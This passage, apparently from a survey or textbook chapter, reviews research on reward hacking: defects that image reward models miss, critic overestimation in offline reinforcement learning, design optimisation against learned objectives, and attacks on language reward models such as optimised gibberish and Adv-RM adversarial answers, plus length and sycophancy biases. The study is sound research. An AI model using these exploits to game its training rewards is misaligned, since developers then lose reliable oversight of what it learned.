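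The defects therefore persisted but didn't clearly become more common. This is expected if the reward model can't detect a defect, because the reward then pushes the generator neither to remove it nor to produce more of it. Training should make a defect more common only if the reward model scores defective images higher, or if the defect tends to accompany something else that raises the score.

### The 202 pairs

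To test the reward models directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but people had judged that only one contained a defect. The table shows how often each scorer gave the defective image the higher score and how often it gave the other image the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

| | Defect-free image | Tie | Defective image | Accuracy |
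|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2's results were consistent with random guessing. The aesthetic score favoured the defect-free image less often than chance would predict, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The detector and ORM usually failed to distinguish the images, giving both the same score in more than 70 per cent of pairs. When their scores differed, the defect-free image scored higher about three times in four.

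The two images in a pair can also differ in colour and composition, so the defective images may have received higher aesthetic scores for reasons unrelated to their defects. A stricter test would add a defect to an otherwise unchanged image.

If the pairs came from a generator before any reward training, the errors lie within its original outputs, but if they came from late in a training run, reward training may have led the generator to those errors. Hong and colleagues describe the images only as model-generated, without naming the generator or the stage of training.

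Other evidence suggests that such defects are common before any reward training. *MagicMirror* (2025), a dataset of 340,000 generated images that people labelled for defects, documents how prevalent anatomical and structural flaws are in text-to-image output. The original Janus-Pro also scored about the same on faithfulness as the trained versions. This kind of defect is therefore very probably within the support of ordinary generators, even if some of the 202 defective images were not.

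### Training without the reward's gradient

Hong and colleagues trained their generators by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that never differentiates the reward. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above average. The update is built from terms of the form

r(x) ∂log p(x)/∂w,

where p(x) is the probability that the generator produces image x. The reward gradient g doesn't appear.

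For a generator that allows both methods, a policy gradient and a backpropagated reward gradient estimate the slope of the average reward with respect to the weights. But the policy gradient uses a limited number of scored images, so the small increase in score from a faint pattern is easily lost among the other differences between the images. The reward gradient directly gives the effect of every pixel value on the score. The Janus-Pro runs therefore show what the reward models score wrongly, but not what a generator would produce if it were trained on their gradients. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward gradient.

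### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer for defects. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and leaves its weights unchanged. What they optimised was the question put to the model, using about 200 labelled images:

1. Start with a plain question about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts.
2. Find the labelled images that the model gets wrong.
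3. Have a language model explain some of these mistakes and rewrite the question.
4. Keep the versions that give the correct answers the highest probability, and repeat from step 2.

One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the model's probability of answering "no" divided by its combined probability of answering "yes" or "no".

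The 80 per cent accuracy may be optimistic, because the paper doesn't describe a test set separate from the images used to tune the question. The training results are more convincing because other models scored them. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised the small generator's realism from 0.452 to 0.576 and its faithfulness from 0.757 to 0.930, though its aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Realism and faithfulness also improved with the other rewards. Janus-Pro could evidently learn to make cleaner images once part of the reward favoured them.

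### Penalising only uncertain rewards

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *GARDO* that a reward model is accurate only within its training distribution, and that generators hack it by producing images outside that distribution. A KL penalty towards the original generator prevents some of this but slows learning, so they apply it only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy.

Their measure of uncertainty compares the reward used in training, r, with two other scorers, the aesthetic score a₁ and ImageReward a₂:

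U(x) = w(r(x)) − ½[ w(a₁(x)) + w(a₂(x)) ],

where w is the share of the other images in the batch that x outscores. Suppose an image beats 95 per cent of the batch on the training reward, 20 per cent on the aesthetic score and 40 per cent on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. An image that scores well on all three has an uncertainty near zero.

The penalty initially applies to the 10 per cent of images with the highest uncertainty, and this share adapts slowly during training. The method also replaces the reference generator with the current one at least every 100 steps. It gives extra weight to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

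He and colleagues also used policy gradient to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One reward measured how accurately the image rendered requested text, and the other was GenEval, a test that uses an object detector. They did not use PickScore or HPSv3 in training.

| | Training reward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text rendering** | | | |
| Original generator | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
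| No penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| **GenEval** | | | |
| Original generator | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached about the same training reward as the run without a penalty and lost much less on the held-out scores. On GenEval, it still ended slightly below the original generator on both held-out scores, so it reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

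In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, by contrast, a KL penalty mostly delayed the problem. Runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards. GARDO did better than the unpenalised run at equal reward, so slower learning can't explain its advantage. It is less clear how much the uncertainty measure contributed, because He et al. don't report a run that penalises a random 10 per cent of images, or one that keeps the reference generator fixed. The extra weight on variety also helped, since without it HPSv3 on the GenEval task was 8.61.

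### What disagreement detects

GARDO's success supports the lack-of-data view less than it seems to. The text reward is a rule that counts the letters someone would have to change to correct the rendered text. A shop sign with perfect spelling and a blurred, noisy background gets full marks, which is correct for what the rule measures. The rule has no training distribution, so it isn't extrapolating. The aesthetic score and ImageReward expose the exploit because they measure something else, which requires them to score the blurred picture reasonably accurately.

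Another experiment, on FLUX.1, used HPSv2 as the reward, which is closer to the theory. GARDO again did better on other scorers than a run with an ordinary KL penalty. But learned scorers can disagree even about images that resemble their training data. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright lighting, complex composition and vivid colours, while PickScore has the opposite tendency. The two would disagree about a garish picture even if both had been trained on thousands like it. Disagreement can therefore reveal an on-manifold exploit if the scorers have different biases.

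### A defect that every scorer misses

An error shared by all the scorers cancels out of their disagreement, just as an error shared by a reward model and a held-out judge cancels out of the gap between their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't show whether an image is good or every scorer overrates it. Suppose each scorer's output is q(x) + eⱼ(x), where q is the true quality and eⱼ is that scorer's error. For any function h, a true quality of q + h with errors eⱼ − h would produce the same scores.

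Adding more scorers helps only as far as their errors are independent. If J scorers have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Real image scorers share only part of their errors. The 202 pairs allow a rough estimate of how GARDO's uncertainty measure would respond to structural defects, treating each pair as a batch of two and HPSv2 as the training reward. The defective image outscores the other in 47 per cent of pairs on HPSv2, 58 per cent on the aesthetic score and 31 per cent on ImageReward. Its average uncertainty is therefore about 0.02, against roughly zero for the defect-free image. ImageReward often scores the defective image lower, but the aesthetic score tends to favour it, which cancels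 most of the signal. With ArtifactReward as the only comparison scorer, the averages would be 0.27 and −0.26, so the choice of comparison scorers matters far more here than the formula.

Even when GARDO flags a defective image, its remedy is to pull the generator towards a reference generator, which probably draws extra fingers too.

### Adding information about defects

One way to correct a reward model's errors is to retrain it on the generator's latest images. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality images. They trained PickScore to rate reference images above generated ones whenever the generated images scored higher on average. The resulting generator had almost the same PickScore as one trained in the ordinary way (22.78 against 22.82), but expert raters preferred its image quality in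 70 per cent of comparisons. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so this training could teach the reward model to accept Qwen-Image's defects.

Collecting more pairwise votes doesn't seem to be enough. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 5 million human choices between images. When they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against it, the reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell. They attribute this to properties that pairwise votes rarely reflect, such as whether every requested object is present.

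They therefore added checklists for the prompt's requirements and detectors for known exploits, such as garbled text that nobody requested. If a detector fires, an image with an above-average preference reward loses that reward, but an image that passes gets no bonus. Hong and colleagues instead used ArtifactReward directly as a reward, which a generator could learn to exploit like any other.

With the full set of rewards, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on a leaderboard based on blind human votes, equivalent to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with the original. The gain comes from the whole recipe, so it doesn't show how much the vetoes contributed. A generator can still earn a higher reward through an exploit that the detector misses. Developers can also write detectors only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

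## Policies trained through a critic and designs optimised against a learned objective

Researchers can measure how well a simulated robot actually performs, which they can rarely do for an image's quality. They run the robot's policy, add up the rewards it earns, and subtract the total from the learned model's prediction. The difference is how much the model overestimates the policy's performance.

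Here the reward model is usually a critic, Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. A deterministic policy π chooses one action for each state. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the standard rule for training it, the deterministic policy gradient:

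∂J/∂w = E[ (∂π(s)/∂w)ᵀ ∂Q(s, a)/∂a ], with a = π(s).

J is the policy's expected return, w is its weights, and the average is over states. The critic's derivative with respect to the action is the reward gradient g, so this is the same Kᵀg that updates an image generator. If a little more torque at the knee would raise Q in some state, the update makes the policy apply more torque in that state. Many newer policies take random noise z as an input. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) writes them as a = f(s, z), which has the same form as an image generator.

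A critic differs from an image reward model in how it learns. Its training data are recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The critic's training target includes its own score for the action the policy would take next. If the critic overrates that action, the error passes into the score for the previous action. Meanwhile, the policy tends to move towards actions the critic overrates.

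### Learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose the agent can't try anything out and has to learn from a fixed set of recorded steps. The critic's scores for unrecorded actions are then extrapolations, and gradient ascent takes the policy to wherever those extrapolations are highest. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They demonstrated it with DDPG, a standard algorithm based on the deterministic policy gradient, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. In each of three experiments, an agent learned only from steps that another agent had taken:

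- **Final buffer.** The data were all the steps from another agent's training run of 1 million steps, with strong random noise added to its actions for variety.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side for 1 million steps on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent supplied 1 million steps of expert behaviour.

The agent that collected no data did much worse than the data-collecting agent in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. When the data-collecting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the poor result was added to the data, but the actions the other agent preferred could go untested for the whole run. In the imitation experiment, the agent soon stopped choosing the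 expert's actions and chose others that the critic overrated.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained an agent on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its predicted values became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and larger datasets didn't close the gap. More data didn't help in the earlier example of data on a line either.

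Training data that covers more of the action space can help. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary critic-trained agent scored −1.9 after learning from expert data and 30.5 after learning from random actions. Copying the recorded actions scored 107.0 with the expert data and 2.1 with the random data. Random actions are poor examples to copy, but they give the critic data on much more of the action space. Wider coverage isn't always enough, though. After learning from random actions, the same agent scored only 11.3 on Hopper and 4.1 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

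*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how far the chosen actions are from the data, which none of the experiments above did. It compares several ways of steering a policy with a critic's gradient. The method that produced the actions with the highest Q values also produced the actions farthest from their nearest neighbours in the dataset, and the agent performed poorly. This is fairly direct evidence that the critic's highest scores can go to actions far from the data.

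Whether these actions are off a manifold depends on how the data were collected. If an expert acts without noise, it takes one action in each state, so the recorded state-action pairs lie on a surface and any change to the action moves the pair off it. If the data collector adds noise to every motor, the recorded actions fill the action space around each choice, so there is no thin surface to leave. The policy can still move to actions that the data cover sparsely or not at all. In both cases the reference distribution is the recorded behaviour. The robot can physically perform all these actions, and some may be good.

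### Overestimation when the agent collects its own data

Critics also overestimate the value of actions when agents keep testing their own actions. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to overestimate that action's value, even if all ten actions are common in its data.

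Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved that a similar bias arises when a policy follows the critic's gradient. A small enough step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's score at least as much as an equally long step along the true gradient would, and raises the true value at most as much. The critic therefore overestimates the updated policy's value, provided it doesn't underestimate the value of the policy that the true gradient would have produced.

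In DDPG agents that collected their own data, the critic clearly overestimated returns on both Hopper and Walker2d. Its average estimate over 10,000 states was higher than the average discounted return from 1,000 runs of the current policy.

Off-data actions are a weaker explanation here, because the agent's recent data come from policies much like its current one. They may still contribute a little, since each update moves the policy to slightly different actions that the agent has not yet tried. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two problems separately. Maximising over actions selects optimistic errors in either setting, and a fixed dataset adds the risk that the selected action is outside the data.

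Fujimoto and colleagues greatly reduced the overestimation by training two critics and using the lower of their two estimates in the target. Their algorithm, TD3, also adds random noise to the actions in the target so that nearby actions get similar values. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the added noise as a response to policies that overfit to peaks in the critic. The technique resembles the flattened reward that Kim and Sim used for image generators.

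### Restricting the policy to familiar actions

If actions outside the data cause most of the overestimation on fixed datasets, then preventing the policy from choosing them should remove most of it. Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, built such a restriction into the policy:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder on the dataset, so that the decoder turns a state and a short list of latent numbers into an action like those recorded in similar states.
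2. Freeze the decoder, and train a policy that outputs latent numbers between −2 and 2, a range that typical values rarely exceed.
3. Decode the numbers into an action, score it with the critic, and pass the gradient back through the decoder to the policy.

This is the same precaution as optimising the input noise of a frozen image generator with a hard limit on how unusual the noise can be. On Walker2d, Zhou and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with actual returns over 50 runs and found no significant overestimation or underestimation. But their comparison doesn't include an unrestricted agent, and PLAS also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder.

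*Conservative Q-Learning* provides better numbers for BEAR, a related method from Kumar and colleagues. BEAR uses several critics and constrains the statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value on three Hopper datasets. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the other two datasets combine data from several policies.

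| Dataset | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 | −7 |
| Medium-expert | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 | −43 |
| Mixed | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 | −11 |

Using two critics worked well when the agent collected its own data, but it fails badly when the agent learns from a fixed dataset, probably because all the critics train on the same data and are therefore inaccurate on the same inputs.

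BEAR's overestimates are more than 99.99 per cent smaller than those of the two critics. This percentage probably exaggerates how wrong a critic is about any single unfamiliar action. A critic's targets contain its own estimates, so an error that grows slightly with each update can become extremely large. The constraint seems mainly to prevent this growth.

The remaining error can still be serious. Zhou and colleagues' best Hopper policies earned about 3,600 points per run. If those points are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, their discounted value is about 360 at the usual discount factor of 0.99. BEAR's error on the mixed data is nearly four times that value. It isn't clear whether this error involves familiar actions, because Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that BEAR's policies almost never satisfy its constraint.

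Some overestimation should remain even with a perfect constraint. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a finite, deterministic environment, extrapolation error disappears if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions, since one attempt is enough to show what an action does. One attempt isn't enough when outcomes are random. If a risky jump succeeds one time in ten and the dataset contains a single attempt that happened to succeed, the critic will learn that the jump always works, and a policy restricted to the data can still choose it.

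Leaving the data isn't always harmful either. Zhou and colleagues let the policy adjust each decoded action by a limited amount. Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1. The table gives scores for policies trained on the medium datasets.

| Largest adjustment | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.9 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Walker2d | 44.6 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
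| HalfCheetah | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 40.4 |

A small adjustment helped all three robots. Larger ones ruined Hopper's policy but hardly affected HalfCheetah's, so distance from the data is a poor measure of harm unless we also know how well the critic extrapolates on that task.

CQL, the method in the last column of the earlier table, changes the critic instead of constraining the policy. Its training lowers the scores of actions that the critic currently rates highly and raises the scores of recorded actions. The critic's predictions were then slightly too low on all three datasets. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that this approach tends to underestimate too much.

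Recent work keeps this diagnosis but improves the models of the data. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a Gaussian model of the recorded actions can assign high probability to actions that almost never occur. For example, if a robot always passes an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of those actions steers it into the obstacle. The method fits a more flexible flow model and uses its probabilities to decide where to lower the critic's scores. Flow models can also serve as policies, but *Q-Flow* (2026) reports that passing the critic's gradient back through their many sampling steps makes training noisy and unstable.

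### Designs optimised against a learned objective

Engineers face a similar problem when they have measurements of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, and want a better one. They can train a network f to predict a design's measured value and then follow its gradient with respect to the design. Usually no generator restricts the search, so it is as unconstrained as gradient ascent on pixels. But f's training targets are real measurements and don't depend on its own predictions, so its errors don't feed back into its targets and grow, as a critic's can.

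Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, adapted the idea behind CQL to this problem. Their method, COMs, trains the network on the exploits that a search would find:

1. Take a design x with measured value y from the dataset.
2. Follow the gradient of the current f for 50 steps to reach a new design x′, which f probably overrates.
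3. Update f to reduce (f(x) − y)² + α[f(x′) − f(x)], which fits the measurement while lowering the score of x′ relative to x.
4. Repeat, adjusting α to keep the average gap between the scores of new and recorded designs below a fixed limit.

After training, the search starts from the best recorded designs and again takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the inflated scores. In the line example, this training would work like a penalty on large weights, removing the exploit but also shrinking the correct coefficient somewhat.

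Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table shows the true value of the median design on four of the tasks.

| Task | Numbers per design | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 60 | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 56 | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper's controller | 5,126 | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
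| Superconductor | 86 | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

COMs did much better than plain ascent on the three robot tasks, although its median design beat the best recorded design only on D'Kitty, and only slightly. When each method was scored by the best of its 128 designs, COMs had a normalised average of 0.985 over all seven tasks, against 0.750 for plain ascent. Plain ascent could also find good designs, but they got worse if the search continued, and nobody could tell when to stop without the true objective.

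In the controller task, each design is a list of 5,126 network weights, and the dataset contains 3,200 designs. The recorded designs therefore don't vary at all in more than 1,900 directions, and the measurements can't determine the slope of f in any of those directions.

Plain ascent won on superconductors, but the benchmark's "true" value for that task comes from another learned model, which might share some of f's errors. Its win was more convincing on a task with exact measurements, finding an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to certain proteins. Plain ascent's median there was 0.609, compared with 0.497 for COMs and 0.439 for the best recorded sequence. Every string of eight DNA letters is a valid design, so the search can't produce an invalid one. This fits Trabucco and colleagues' view that plain ascent fails by leaving the manifold of valid designs. However, they don't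 report how far the designs are from the data, and they leave open why ascent leaves the manifold.

Another explanation for the failures is that neural networks are too jagged. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) smoothed the network during training, and again around the current design before each step of the search. It had the best results on four of six tasks in a comparison that included COMs. Since both remedies work, we can't tell from their success whether the inflated designs were far from the data or on narrow peaks close to it.

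Later work on design mostly accepts the off-data explanation. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) warns of "objective (or reward) hacking" where the learned model extrapolates, and describes methods that use the learned model to guide a generative model of designs. *Diversity By Design* (2025) adds a term to the objective that matches the distribution of proposed designs to a reference distribution, which also keeps them varied. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the task as ranking designs. Ranking doesn't remove the basic problem, because a model can rank every recorded design correctly and still rank a bad new one first.

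## Gibberish and readable exploits of language reward models

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Unlike a robot's torque, a token can't be changed slightly, so the score has no derivative with respect to it. Developers therefore usually train text generators by policy gradient, which uses the scores but not the reward gradient, as Hong and colleagues did with Janus-Pro. As a result, most evidence on language reward models shows which errors a search can find, but not where a generator would end up if it followed these models' gradients.

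### Reward gradients through relaxed tokens

A few recent methods pass reward gradients to text generators. A language reward model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the model's score has a derivative with respect to that vector. These methods usually replace the generator's choice of token with an average of the embeddings, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the generator gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" a probability of 0.4, the reward model receives 0.6 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "bad". The gradient then shows how to shift the probabilities to raise the score.

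In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) used this approach to train a 4-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The best version gave the reward model real tokens but computed the gradient as though it had received the average. It reached a test reward of 0.763, against 0.617 and 0.510 for two policy-gradient methods. The version that used averages throughout reached only 0.590. The same sentiment classifier supplied both the training and test rewards, so these results can't show whether the reviews became more positive or the generator found phrases that the classifier overrates.

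Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, worked with diffusion language models, which start with every position masked and fill in a few tokens at a time. They measure how far an averaged vector is from the nearest real embedding:

D = minₖ ‖ Σⱼ qⱼEⱼ − Eₖ ‖,

where qⱼ is the probability of token j and Eⱼ is its embedding. The distance is zero when the generator is certain and tends to grow as it becomes less certain. Training showed the reward model only real embeddings, so an average of two ordinary words can lie outside its training data, much as the average of a panda and a lion is a picture of neither. Their method mixes the average with the embedding of a sampled token, and gives the real token more weight where the generator is less certain.

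It isn't clear how much this distance matters. When the generator sampled cautiously on one set of prompts, the best of four answers had an average reward of 2.19 with averaged vectors and 2.95 with real tokens. When it sampled more freely, the averaged vectors did slightly better, with 3.95 against 3.62. All the methods output real tokens, so an exploit that depends on an in-between vector can't carry over to the finished text.

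Tejaswi and colleagues also varied the number of gradient steps at each stage of writing. Beyond four steps, a held-out judge's score collapsed. On two of the three prompt sets, the reward apparently began to fall too, which suggests the optimisation was breaking down. On the third, the reward rose until about five steps, which looks more like reward hacking.

Other methods use reward gradients only during generation. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses them to pick single tokens to insert, and warns that the gradients can be noisy and inconsistent in meaning. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) computes the gradient once per decoding step and reuses it for several tokens, which makes guidance up to 4.4 times faster. None of these experiments shows what a text generator produces after long training on the gradient of a general reward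 model.

### What a manifold can mean for text

Token sequences are discrete points, so they have no tangent or normal directions. "Manifold" is therefore a looser term for text than for images, and has at least two meanings.

For language, the manifold can mean the set of fluent texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible sequences of 2,048 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, just as nearly every list of pixel values looks like static.

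The manifold can also mean a region of a model's internal representation. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of real numbers before it computes the score. This space has distances and directions, so researchers can measure how far an answer's vector is from those of ordinary answers. The same answer can be on the manifold in one sense and off it in the other.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

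Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for exploits far from fluent text. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a reward model's score, but replaced each token it wrote with another, according to a fixed mapping, before the reward model read the text. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The table shows average scores on 100 prompts and how often a response outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

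| | Llama-based reward model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based reward model | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, tokens read with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, vocabulary shuffled at random | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimised response repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the logistic formula that developers commonly use to train reward models, that gap implies odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

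The random tokens are the most informative row because they are as far from fluent text as the optimised gibberish, yet score far below real answers. The shuffled text scored even worse before training, averaging −18.15 and beating GPT-5 only 1.1 per cent of the time. Leaving the data is therefore not enough to earn a high score. Most of the space outside fluent text gets low scores, so a search has to find the rare regions where the score is inflated. CLIP is much easier to exploit in this respect, because gradient ascent reaches high scores from almost any starting noise.

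The control rules out the idea that a reward model overrates everything unfamiliar. It doesn't show that the location of the gibberish is irrelevant, since the inflated regions may still exist because no training example constrained the score there.

Zhang and colleagues also scored truncated versions of the responses. For the first kind of gibberish, the average score was about +7 after 1,792 tokens and rose above +30 at the full 2,048. They suggest that the reward model's reaction to these patterns depends on length. But training scored only complete responses, so it didn't optimize the truncated versions for high scores. A search for short gibberish might also succeed.

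Ordinary training is unlikely to end in such text. The token table kept the attacking model away from fluent answers, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual KL penalty for departing from the original generator. As a rough calculation, suppose the original generator gives each token of the gibberish a probability of 1 in 100,000. A model that always writes the same 2,048 tokens of gibberish then has a KL divergence of about 23,600 from the original. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it would lose 2,360 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's average. The penalty would be smaller for repeated fragments, because a language model comes to expect them. For a flattering opening that the original generator writes once in a hundred answers, the penalty would be less than half a point.

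### Answers on which reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched much closer to ordinary language. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. If the target's score r is above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the attacking model receives

r − λj,

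where j is the second reward model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward.

The large λ makes sense if we split the scores as for held-out judges, into true quality q, shared error s and separate errors a and b. The objective becomes

a − λb − (λ − 1)(q + s).

With λ = 1, quality cancels out and the search maximises only disagreement, so it can find good answers that one model rates even higher than the other. With λ = 10, the objective also rises by nine points for every point that q + s falls, so the search favours bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used a third reward model as the ground truth. They counted an attack as successful if the target model scored the answer above average but the third model scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93 per cent of the time, and a version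 with equal weights 16 per cent.

They keep an answer as an adversarial example only if it passes two tests:

1. The target scores it above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.
2. The disagreement r − λj is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.

Researchers attacked three large reward models and asked four people to compare the resulting answers with other answers to the same prompts. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the answer that people thought was worse higher than the other one.

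| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary training continued too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

The answers are mostly readable but not always fluent. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, and the 340B model gave them to answers without punctuation. The 70B model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, so readable and unreadable exploits aren't sharply distinct. Ordinary training found fewer clear failures. In the simulation, generators trained for too long often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

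The attacks transferred only weakly or not at all between the three reward models, partly because the method selects for errors that a second model doesn't share. Llama 405B, used as an automated judge, agreed that the attack was worse in only 24 per cent of the pairs for the 70B model, compared with 83 per cent for people. It did much better on the other two reward models, so it may share errors with the 70B model, which also derives from Llama.

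Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these examples to the reward model's training data. They paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary one and marked the adversarial answer as worse, without collecting new human labels. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the same attack no longer worked. Generators trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. The best quality they reached rose only slightly in the simulation, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later.

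Adding many more examples to the retraining made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar, and the whole procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Exploits may remain even when one attack fails to find any. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that Adv-RM can't find an answer that both reward models overrate.

### Length and flattery

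The best-known biases of language reward models are probably shared errors of this kind. Annotators choose longer answers disproportionately often, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Reward models trained on similar choices are likely to learn the same bias. A search for disagreement between them would then miss padding. The formula above would even steer Adv-RM away from padding, because the objective falls as the shared error rises.

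Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a statistically significant preference for agreement in all five models it tested, though the preference was much weaker in the four newer models than in the older one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) samples 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user for each prompt that contains a user's mistaken view. It then measures the share of prompts on which the agreeing answers have the higher average score. This share varies by subject and by how the user applies pressure, and it is slightly higher when the user asks "Are you sure?".

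Long answers and agreeable answers are fluent and common in the training data, so they are on-manifold exploits in the narrow sense that they exploit errors in a region the data cover well. How much of the error belongs to the reward model is debatable. If annotators prefer longer answers, the model has learned their preference correctly, and the error lies in using that preference as a measure of quality.

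Penalising all length can remove useful information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing a single bias redirects the optimisation towards others. Replacing human preferences with a checklist doesn't necessarily help. In one case the paper cites, items that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and answers again grew longer.

### Fluent answers that are outliers inside a model

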